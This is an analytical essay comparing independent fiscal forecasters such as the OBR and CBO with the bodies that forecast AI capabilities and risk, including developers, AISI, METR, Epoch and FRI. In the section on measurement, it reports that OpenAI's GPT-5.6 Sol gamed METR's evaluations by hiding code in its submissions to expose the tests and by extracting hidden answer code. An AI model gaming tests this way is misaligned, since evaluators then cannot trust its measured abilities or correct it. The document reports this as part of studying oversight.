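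The same Congress kept CBO, which, like OTA, worked for Congress and had produced findings that annoyed Republicans. Congressional budget procedure relies on CBO's cost estimates, and in the budget fight of late 1995 Republicans insisted that President Clinton accept a balanced-budget plan measured with CBO's forecasts. Many members valued OTA's studies, but no bill had to wait for one, so Congress could close the office without interrupting its legislative work.

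The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is an imperfect comparison because its closure had several causes. Some Republicans resented its doubts about missile defence, and others thought its studies took too long. The new majority also wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own spending first, and OTA was an easy choice because it was small and had few supporters.

### What protects an independent forecaster

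A statute alone does not secure an institution's independence. The US Office of Technology Assessment and Hungary's Fiscal Council both had one, and the UK's 2011 Act did not stop Kwarteng from announcing his 2022 mini-budget without an official forecast. But a statute forces opponents to find a majority to change it or a way around it, which takes time and attracts attention. How much this deters governments is conjecture, because there is no record of the attacks they decided against.

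George Osborne, the chancellor who created the OBR, gave MPs a veto over its appointments so that nobody could doubt its independence. Whether the veto would stop a determined government is also conjecture. In September 2026, seven of the Treasury Committee's 11 members belonged to the governing party, so the committee could have blocked a loyalist only if some of them defied their own chancellor. Hungary's parliament also elected the original members of its council, but this gave them little protection once one party held two thirds of the seats.

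The best-supported explanation for why some institutions survive is that politicians depend on their forecasts. The Congress that abolished OTA kept CBO, whose forecasts it needed. CBO's rising budget in 2026 also fits this explanation, as does the case of Hungary, where the finance ministry made its own forecasts and didn't need the council's. But these are only three cases, and each has other possible causes. The British Treasury may also depend on the OBR less than it appears to. Chote recalled that the OBR at one point had only six macroeconomists and drew on the equivalent of about 125 full-time staff elsewhere in government. Those officials would still be available if a chancellor took the forecast back.

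Taken together, the cases suggest that lenders protect independent forecasters less than the events of 2022 alone would imply. The fall in bond prices ended Kwarteng's plan, and later chancellors have good reason to avoid repeating it. But it is conjecture that lenders were defending the OBR, and they did not save Hungary's council. Lenders may react only when a government sidelines its forecaster while also borrowing heavily. In a boom, a government could sideline its forecaster for years without lenders reacting.

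These cases are well known because something dramatic happened. Most of the world's 55 or so councils have never faced a government with both the motive and the votes to remove them, so their survival is weak evidence of which protections work.

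## Who forecasts AI today and who pays for it

AI has no counterpart to the OBR or CBO. No government has given an independent body the job of forecasting what AI systems will be able to do by a given date (capability forecasts) or how likely or large a harm from AI will be (risk forecasts). Companies, government institutes, charities and international panels each supply some of this information, and politicians can choose whichever they like.

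In a 2025 speech on the EU budget, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that AI had once seemed likely to approach human reasoning around 2050 and that she now expected this "already next year". The evidence the Commission later released for her prediction included public remarks by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, whose companies all benefit when investors expect fast progress. Nobody can score the prediction, because there is no agreed test for whether AI is approaching human reasoning. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) quoted the remark and concluded that Europe has limited awareness of progress in the most advanced AI.

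### What developers publish about themselves

The companies that build the most capable AI models can test a new model long before the public sees it. They also know how much they use AI in their own research, which benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) cannot measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring this use requires direct evidence from inside the companies. The amount of use matters to every forecaster because if AI does more of the work of building its successors, progress could be faster than past trends suggest.

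Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some of this evidence in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index rates the company's research tasks from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" a task at level 4, doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. A reader could therefore conclude that AI does about a quarter of Anthropic's research, nearly all of it, or none of it, depending on which level they count as AI doing the work.

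The company built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to do the rating. Claude therefore helped to rate itself, and nobody outside the company can repeat the exercise. However, an outside research institute, Epoch AI, designed the scale. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its staff's, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. It has urged other developers to publish similar figures, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*.

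Outside checks of this kind can find mistakes. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used a staff survey as evidence about whether AI could automate its research. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. It recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options, and cited research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make and had no remaining complaint about how the company presented its evidence. It still objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the danger of a large speed-up before AI research became fully automatic.

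Anthropic appeared to claim that its Mythos model had made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the company had not made clear what the claim meant or how confident it was in it, and that almost nothing about the underlying survey was public. Redwood thought the claim, if true, would radically change its own forecasts.

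Developers' explicit forecasts are usually less precise than their measurements. Anthropic has described three possible futures: progress stalls, AI keeps making research more efficient under human direction, or AI improves itself without people. It considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trends so far, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That is weak evidence about when the trends will end, because a trend that is about to flatten can look the same as one that will continue.

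Outside forecasters often have to rely on what developers decide to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". It warned that outsiders may be unable to detect or rule out an extreme acceleration in advance.

### The British and American institutes

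The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test advanced models for their governments. AISI was founded in 2023 and has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Among other subjects, it studies whether models can help with cyberattacks or with dangerous chemistry and biology. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (CSO Online, 2026), and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the US Commerce Department.

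Neither institute has the OBR's independence from ministers. Their departments control their budgets and senior appointments. Both were called the AI Safety Institute until politicians renamed them in 2025 without new legislation, the British one in February and the American one in June. With the new names, the British institute's priorities shifted towards security, and the American institute's towards standards and competitiveness.

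Developers give the institutes early access to models voluntarily, so a developer that disliked a finding could withhold its next model. The institute could not legally compel access. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business have also contributed to a research fund that AISI runs. None of this shows that either institute has softened a result, and AISI has published many findings about how easily people can bypass developers' safeguards.

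A government may also want its institute to reach particular conclusions. Ministers who hope to attract AI companies may prefer reassuring results, while a security ministry may prefer alarming ones. In budget forecasting, the temptation is mostly toward optimism, so outsiders know which error to look for.

### METR, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute

Three American non-profits supply much of the public evidence on AI progress. METR measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Epoch AI tracks and projects computing power, spending and benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose founders include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asks experts and practised forecasters for probabilities and later scores their accuracy.

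METR, Epoch and FRI are independent of governments, but their money comes from a small circle of donors who care about AI. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free model access and computing credits. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists. The largest funder of both Epoch and FRI has been Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and one of Coefficient's former heads now works at Anthropic.

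Open Philanthropy has long treated AI as a serious danger, so a grantee might feel pressure to forecast fast progress and high risk. FRI's 2022 tournament gives some reassurance. Skilled forecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, against 3% for AI experts. FRI published both numbers prominently, which it would have had little reason to do if it were shading its results to please a worried donor.

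Epoch has closer commercial ties to developers. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Its contract prevented it from disclosing this until OpenAI announced its o3 model the following month. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who the customer was. OpenAI also received most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only orally not to train its models on them. Epoch's managers later said they should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

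OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems. When Epoch tested the public version in April 2025, it solved about 10%. The difference doesn't prove that OpenAI misused its access, because the company had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems. Epoch also published a result that embarrassed its customer. But for a month readers had judged the benchmark without knowing about Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI, and a public body with the OBR's reporting duties could hardly have kept such a customer secret.

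Developers also pay for forecasts. Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch's 2025 report on what AI might look like in 2030. Epoch disclosed this when it published the report and took responsibility for the conclusions. This arrangement is better than the one for FrontierMath, but it still leaves a forecaster hoping for more work from a company whose prospects it has just assessed.

### International panels

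Governments attending Britain's 2023 AI summit asked for a shared review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Negele and colleagues note that 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated experts to contribute. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between because the evidence was changing fast. AISI provides the secretariat, so a British government department supports the project, but the report's writers control its contents.

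The report summarises research and sets out disagreements. It treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible in the years to 2030. That is a fair summary of what experts believe, but no outcome could prove it wrong.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, by 117 votes to two. The United States, where most leading developers are based, voted against. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or employer. Under the resolution, the panel is to produce an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it, with the first timed for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The panel has wide international backing but cannot compel American companies to hand over anything.

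### The checklist applied to AI

The table applies the earlier independence checks to these forecasters, with the OBR for comparison.

| Forecaster | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Access to developers' information | Publishes forecasts | Publishes its errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Their own boards | Investors and customers | Full, for their own models | Some, often vague | No regular review |
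| AISI | A UK department | The same department | Voluntary, often before release | Trends, which it says are not predictions | Reports when models break its trends |
| CAISI | The US Commerce Department | Congress, through the department | Voluntary | Mostly test results | No regular review |
| METR | Its own board | Donors, with free access from developers | Voluntary | Trends, sometimes extended forward | Revises old estimates |
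| Epoch AI | Its own board | Donors and customers, including developers | Mostly public data | Yes | Occasionally |
| FRI | Its own board | Mainly one grant-maker | Mostly public data | Yes, as probabilities | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | The UK government chose the chair | Mainly the UK government | Mostly published research | Scenarios | No regular review |
| UN panel | The General Assembly | UN funds and voluntary contributions | Mostly published research | Assesses the evidence | Too new to have a record |
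| OBR | The chancellor, with MPs' consent | The Treasury | Legal right to government data, none to developers' | Yes | Yes, every year |

The forecasters with the best information have the most at stake, while those most independent of the developers work mainly from public data. AISI and METR come closest to having both access and independence, but they rely on developers' goodwill for that access.

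The last column may be the easiest to improve, because a forecaster doesn't need permission to review its own record. The law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its forecasts every year. FRI is the only AI forecaster in the table that routinely scores forecasts, which it can do because it asks for probabilities of events that either happen or don't.

### AISI's two broken trends

AISI's estimates of AI progress in hacking are the clearest recent case of outside observers falling behind. The institute measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a success rate of 80%, at which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes.

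In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied.

With a doubling time of $T$ months, a horizon $H_0$ grows after $m$ months to

$$H(m) = H_0 \cdot 2^{m/T}$$

Starting from a horizon of 16 minutes, AISI's November estimate gives about 2.1 hours two years later. The February estimate, which replaced it within three months, gives 9.2 hours. Someone planning defences around the November estimate would have prepared for a much weaker attacker than the February one implies.

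AISI had checked whether the February estimate depended on any one model. When it dropped each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This sensible check tested whether the past data were consistent, but it could not show whether the next models would follow the same curve. AISI calls the curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", so strictly speaking it has made no failed forecast. Readers who want a forecast will still extend the curve, because they have little other evidence.

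AISI's earlier estimate of progress was based too heavily on a past period when progress was slower, so it would have been too low. The OBR made a similar mistake on productivity, but in the opposite direction.

AISI can't say exactly how far the new models exceeded its trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). With no limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest.

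Other measurements support the general pace. AISI calculates from METR's data that horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR's headline estimate in March 2025 was about seven months, based on models going back to 2019, though METR noted signs that progress had sped up. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research used METR's method with ten security professionals and found that hacking horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. All three results rely on METR's method, so a flaw in it could affect them all.

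Mythos Preview also stood out on Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Based on that index, *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that the model advanced in two months as far as AI would normally advance in more than half a year. Anthropic included internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, and outsiders had to trust Anthropic for much of the jump.

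### Experts who expected too little

FRI's 2022 tournament allows a stricter test because its participants gave probabilities in advance. They included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. FRI later checked what probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
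| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results in the table were closely related, because the same advances in language models drove them all. They are better read as one large surprise than as four separate ones. Both groups missed it, and the superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting skill, missed it by more than the experts did. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500.

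An earlier contest had a similar outcome. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected the best system to score 12.7% on MATH, and it scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%. Their forecast was too high, however, on a test of whether image-recognition systems could resist deliberately misleading pictures. They expected 70.4%, and the actual score was 66.6%.

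### Where forecasters expected too much

Resistance to misleading pictures is more a matter of reliability than of raw ability, and overly optimistic predictions are easier to find about AI's practical use than about its test results. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ many radiologists.

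In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools sped up 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade the tools on each of 246 tasks. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Economists whom METR consulted expected 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. The work took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers still believed afterwards that it had sped them up. The study was small, and METR has since said that newer tools probably do save time.

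Developers have also predicted faster progress than occurred. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic did not report a share of roughly that size for its own code until 2026, and it uses its own product unusually heavily. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, predicted very rapid progress. According to a later self-assessment, the measurable parts of its first-year predictions had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

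This record suggests that forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on well-defined tests and overestimate how quickly that ability would change ordinary work. Nobody has compiled a full list of AI forecasts and their outcomes, so the pattern may partly reflect which mistakes people remember. If the pattern is real, a council that raised or lowered every AI forecast would correct one error and worsen the other.

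### What CBO and the OBR assume about AI

Fiscal councils already have to forecast AI's effects, because faster productivity growth raises tax receipts. In August 2025 a British MP asked whether the chancellor would commission an AI impact assessment from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Replying for the Treasury in *Artificial Intelligence*, Reynolds (2025) said that the OBR was responsible for judgements about AI in the official forecast. The British government therefore has an official forecast of AI's effect on growth, but no official forecast of AI's capabilities.

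CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to the 1.1% annual productivity growth it otherwise expects over the next three decades, according to The Center Square, an American news service. This would make output per hour about 3% higher after 30 years. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told the outlet that he would assume a bigger boost, but added that "I don't think anybody can know" the right number.

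Elmendorf and the economists Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner have modelled four ways in which AI could affect the federal budget. In CBO's baseline, government debt rises from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. In their harshest scenario, where AI permanently displaces many workers and income goes almost entirely to owners of capital, debt would reach only about 126%. As with fuel duty, this forecast depends on a doubtful policy assumption. Elmendorf stressed that it holds if Congress does nothing to help the people affected, which he neither expects nor recommends.

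In October 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) assumed that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points by the medium term. It has also estimated a boost of up to 0.8 points over the next decade, mostly after its five-year forecast ends, according to AllMind's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour*. The larger figure is the top of a range for a later period, so the two are consistent.

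The OBR has calculated that productivity growth 0.5 points a year below its forecast would raise borrowing by around £40 billion by 2030-31. In proportion, a 0.2-point shortfall would cost about £16 billion, slightly more than the chancellor's present headroom of £15 billion. The actual cost would be lower because the OBR expects AI's contribution to build up gradually, but part of the published headroom still depends on AI raising productivity as much as the OBR assumes.

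The evidence so far can't confirm that assumption. In an official survey in September 2026, 30% of British businesses reported using some form of AI, double the share two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 1.3% a year between early 2022 and late 2024. AI could explain that increase, but output per worker also went from falling by 3.3% a year to growing by 3.2% a year in hotels and restaurants, where the OBR thinks AI has probably had less effect. In finance and insurance, it grew by only 0.3% a year, well below its rate before the pandemic.

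Data revisions make the OBR's task even harder. In September 2026 Britain's statistics office changed how it estimates hours worked, which raised measured growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. The OBR's old productivity forecasts now look less over-optimistic in some years, but the revision barely changes output per worker, which matters more for tax receipts. The revision is three times as large as the boost the OBR expects from AI, so statisticians may struggle to tell whether that boost has occurred.

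## Whether the case for fiscal councils holds for AI

Policy Exchange, a British think tank, has proposed an Office for Superintelligence that would operate like the OBR, according to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*. The office would advise public bodies and audit how well the government had prepared for advanced AI. But fiscal councils work only because several things are true of budgets, and an AI counterpart would need the same things to be true of AI. The argument from analogy has six premises:

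1. The best-informed forecasters have a stake that bends their forecasts in one direction.
2. An outside body can obtain the information that insiders have.
3. Outturns arrive often, and people agree on what they are.
4. Past regularities help to predict what comes next.
5. Someone in power has to answer to the forecast.
6. Removing the stake removes the main source of error.

Some premises of the case for fiscal councils hold for only some kinds of AI forecast. A capability forecast might predict whether AI can run a month-long research project in 2028. An economic forecast might predict how many office jobs will exist by then, and a risk forecast might estimate the chance that somebody uses AI to start an epidemic.

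### 1. A stake that bends forecasts one way

A finance minister's stake favours optimism, but a developer has several audiences and can gain from errors in any direction.

| Error | How a developer could gain |
|---|---|
| Over-predicting capability | Investors value the company more highly. |
| Under-predicting capability | Governments see less need for new rules. |
| Under-predicting danger | Customers worry less, and regulators impose fewer limits. |
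| Over-predicting danger | The product seems more powerful, and new rules may burden smaller rivals more. |

"Optimistic" therefore has no fixed meaning in AI forecasts. A prediction that AI will do all office work by 2030 is optimistic to a shareholder but pessimistic to an office worker.

A developer can even overstate its model's capabilities and understate its risk in the same statement. Let $c$ be the chance that a model could cause serious harm if nothing restrained it, and $f$ the chance that its safeguards fail, so the risk is $c \times f$. If the true values are 0.4 and 0.2, the risk is 8%. A developer that claims 0.5 and 0.1 overstates what its model can do but puts the risk at only 5%.

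Some evidence supports each motive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, would arrive by 2027. He was also raising money for an investment fund based on that view. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argued that such financial incentives call for intense scrutiny. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that AI companies have reason to resist some regulation to protect future profits. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that they may avoid studying or publicising anything that could hurt sales or bring stricter rules. By contrast, the online essay *AGI Hype* argues that the industry benefits when policymakers focus on the danger of human extinction.

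The public statements of AI company leaders lean towards fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* compares them with forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 300 experts. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The panel's typical forecasts were for much slower progress. This gap doesn't prove that the leaders were biased, because independent experts have themselves underestimated AI.

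The panel's industry members, however, made much the same forecasts as its academics, economists and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This is a weak test of whether a stake in AI affects forecasts, since only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies. Still, if working in the industry strongly distorted judgement, the effect should have shown up. The distortion may come mainly from having to raise money and speak in public.

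Warnings about danger are harder to interpret. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. In September, as OpenAI's leaders promoted GPT-6 Astra as a leap towards AGI, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted an insider as saying "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Solving alignment here means finding a way to make far more capable systems do what people intend. A sceptic can read such warnings as advertising. One reader of *AGI Hype* described this as a problem for sincere people, who have to make the same prediction as a dishonest promoter.

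The premise therefore fails as stated, but this may make an independent forecaster more useful. Readers who know that a treasury adds half a point to its growth forecasts can subtract it, but they can't correct a developer's forecast that way without knowing which audience it was for. It would also be harder to tell whether the new body had helped. Researchers could check whether a country over-predicted growth less after creating a fiscal council, but AI forecasts have no equivalent error to check.

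### 2. Information an outsider can obtain

A finance ministry's main advantage over an independent forecaster is its data on taxes already collected. These records follow standard definitions, go back decades and belong to the state, so legislators can require officials to share them. An AI developer's advantage is its knowledge of unreleased models, failed experiments and how much computing power it plans to use for training, all of which are trade secrets that a rival could use.

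IFP says AI companies don't have to disclose most of their crucial information about AI progress. One example concerns training a model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. This method has driven much recent progress, but outsiders have a poor understanding of how much models will improve with more of it. Companies used to be more open. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training and data.

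Independent testers get inside access, but on the developer's terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the company let METR's staff read the model's raw reasoning and told them about internal incidents. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report. METR says that it changed no conclusion because of this review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, a right the Treasury does not have over the OBR's report. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

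Inside information may also help less with AI than it does with budgets. A finance ministry writes its own spending plans, but an AI developer often doesn't know what its next model will be able to do until after training it. Outsiders with public data can forecast reasonably well over a short period. In a survey about AI in 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

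Access would help most where inside and outside measurements conflict. IFP notes that Anthropic's testing suggested its Mythos models had sped up the trend in AI capability, while Epoch AI's independent scores showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Someone with both sets of results could check whether the difference came from the models or from the choice of tests. Disclosure laws might make that possible, but for now it depends on the company's consent.

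### 3. Frequent outturns that people agree on

British politicians argue about why the government borrowed £152 billion in 2024-25, but they agree on the figure. No similar agreement exists about what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate, but the model often cheated, and the result depends on how METR counts those attempts. In one task, Sol exposed the tests it would face by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

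| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, by the lowest estimate, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. The highest estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

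The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every 4.2 months, as AISI calculated from METR's earlier data, the gap is equivalent to

$$4.2 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{270}{11.3}\right) \approx 19 \text{ months}$$

of progress. A forecaster who predicted 11 hours for June 2026 and one who predicted 270 could each claim to have been right.

METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to assess a model, but it produces a poor outturn, because if testers use the trend to decide which measurement to believe, that measurement can't show whether the trend has continued.

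Even an undisputed test can soon become too easy. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Five months later, it could not get a reliable figure for Sol. According to METR (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed that they would learn little if AI beat human researchers on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, because many already expected the best models to reach the top of its scale by 2027. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR has limited capacity and may measure a model long after its release or not at all, whereas a statistics office can't skip a year when it reports government borrowing.

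Money and clear rules could solve much of the difficulty of measuring AI models. A well-funded testing body could publish its scoring rules before a model was released, build harder tasks in advance and test every important model on a schedule. Economic statistics also depend on conventions, and Britain's recent change to measured hours made the OBR's past productivity forecasts look more accurate.

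Some questions have no test, so the Forecasting Research Institute has asked LEAP members to predict how their fellow panelists will vote on them. In the published survey, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to decide in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. The figure isn't a probability, because someone who is certain that 23% will vote that way gives the same answer as someone who is guessing. Voting provides an agreed result to check forecasts against, but it measures what experts think has happened.

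For catastrophic risks, time may never provide a useful answer. Suppose an observer finds the 2022 tournament's two estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100, 3% from experts and 0.38% from superforecasters, equally credible, and humanity is still here in 2100. The probability that the superforecasters had the better figure becomes

$$\frac{0.9962}{0.9962 + 0.97} \approx 0.507$$

After more than 75 years, the observer's estimate has risen from 50% to about 51%. If extinction occurs, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

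### 4. Past regularities

Budget forecasters depend on patterns such as the share of income that people pay in tax. AI has a few patterns too, such as the steady exponential rise in METR's time horizons.

Forecasters have found it hard to beat simple trends. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the trend. The questions covered climate technology, weapons and other subjects as well as AI, and the simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned things that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen.

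This result raises the question of whether an AI forecasting office is worth paying for, since a spreadsheet can extend a trend for almost nothing. However, somebody has to choose the measure and the starting date, and AISI's two estimates of progress in hacking implied very different futures. Individual releases can also mislead. Negele and colleagues recall that many commentators found GPT-5 underwhelming and some declared that AI progress had stalled, although the model's scores were on trend on several widely used benchmarks.

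Trends are least helpful for predicting what happens if AI takes over AI research. IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that full automation will come by 2028, and a simple METR model in which AI does more than 99% of research tasks by 2032. Even if those dates are right, nobody knows what would follow. Progress could accelerate sharply, continue at today's rate, or slow for lack of suitable data. The OBR faced a similar choice over productivity after 2008, but it had decades of growth figures and earlier recessions to study.

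The past record gives a reasonable basis for forecasting AI capabilities next year, but it is nearly useless for predicting a sudden change of pace, which governments would most like to know about.

### 5. Someone who answers to the forecast

If the OBR forecasts that a British government will break its fiscal rule, the chancellor has to change the budget, change the rule or explain the breach in public. The OBR's leaders have to explain their judgements too. Institute for Government researchers note that these leaders are expected to appear before the Treasury Committee, which helps Parliament hold ministers to account.

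If a respected forecaster announced that AI would be able to design a dangerous virus in 2027, hardly anyone would be obliged to respond. The nearest thing to an exception is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers that sign it must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They must give reasons for the estimate, which can be a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on outside forecasts. All of this goes into a document that the EU's AI Office receives unredacted.

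This links a forecast to consequences, but the developer writes the tiers, decides what risk is acceptable and makes the forecast. British chancellors write their own fiscal rules too, but the OBR exists so that they don't also make the forecast used to test those rules. The Code has no equivalent of the OBR. Following the Code is also only one way for a company to show that it complies with EU law, and the European Commission says the safety chapter applies to a limited number of providers.

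CBO's history suggests that an AI forecasting body could be worth having even before governments have a rule for it to serve. Congress wanted its own budget figures whether or not a fiscal rule was in force. An AI forecast could likewise help a defence ministry or a hospital system prepare without obliging anyone to act.

A binding rule would also give developers a consistent reason to predict later dates if forecasting that a model will soon reach a dangerous tier brought costly safeguards or delays. Frankel found that euro governments' budget forecasts were more optimistic under the deficit limit, and a rule for AI could similarly tempt developers to under-predict capability. Their interest would then bias forecasts in a known direction, as the first premise requires, which would greatly strengthen the case for taking the forecast away from them.

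### 6. How much error the stake explains

Private economists, who had no budget to defend, made most of the same error in forecasting growth as governments did. Forecasters outside the AI companies have also made large shared errors, mostly by underestimating how well AI would do on tests. In one study of how much AI raises the risk of a man-made epidemic, forecasters predicted when AI would reach a certain level on a test. The researchers then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already reached that level. The forecasters were wrong by almost a decade, according to the magazine article *Artificially incautious*.

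Removing the stake could even make a forecast worse. Let $s$ be the part of an error that comes from the stake and $c$ the part that all forecasters share, measured in months, with a positive number for predicting a milestone too early. Then

$$e_{developer} = s + c \qquad\qquad e_{independent} = c$$

Suppose the whole field expects a milestone 12 months too late ($c = -12$), and a developer that wants to impress investors moves its own forecast 9 months earlier. The developer's forecast is then 3 months late, compared with 12 for the independent one. These figures are invented, but company leaders' public predictions and outside forecasters' past predictions appear to err in opposite directions on AI's test results.

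No government could rely on two errors to cancel out, especially when how much the developer exaggerates may depend on whether it is about to raise money. An independent body that publishes its errors can also learn from them, although the OBR took seven years to make its first large correction to its productivity forecasts.

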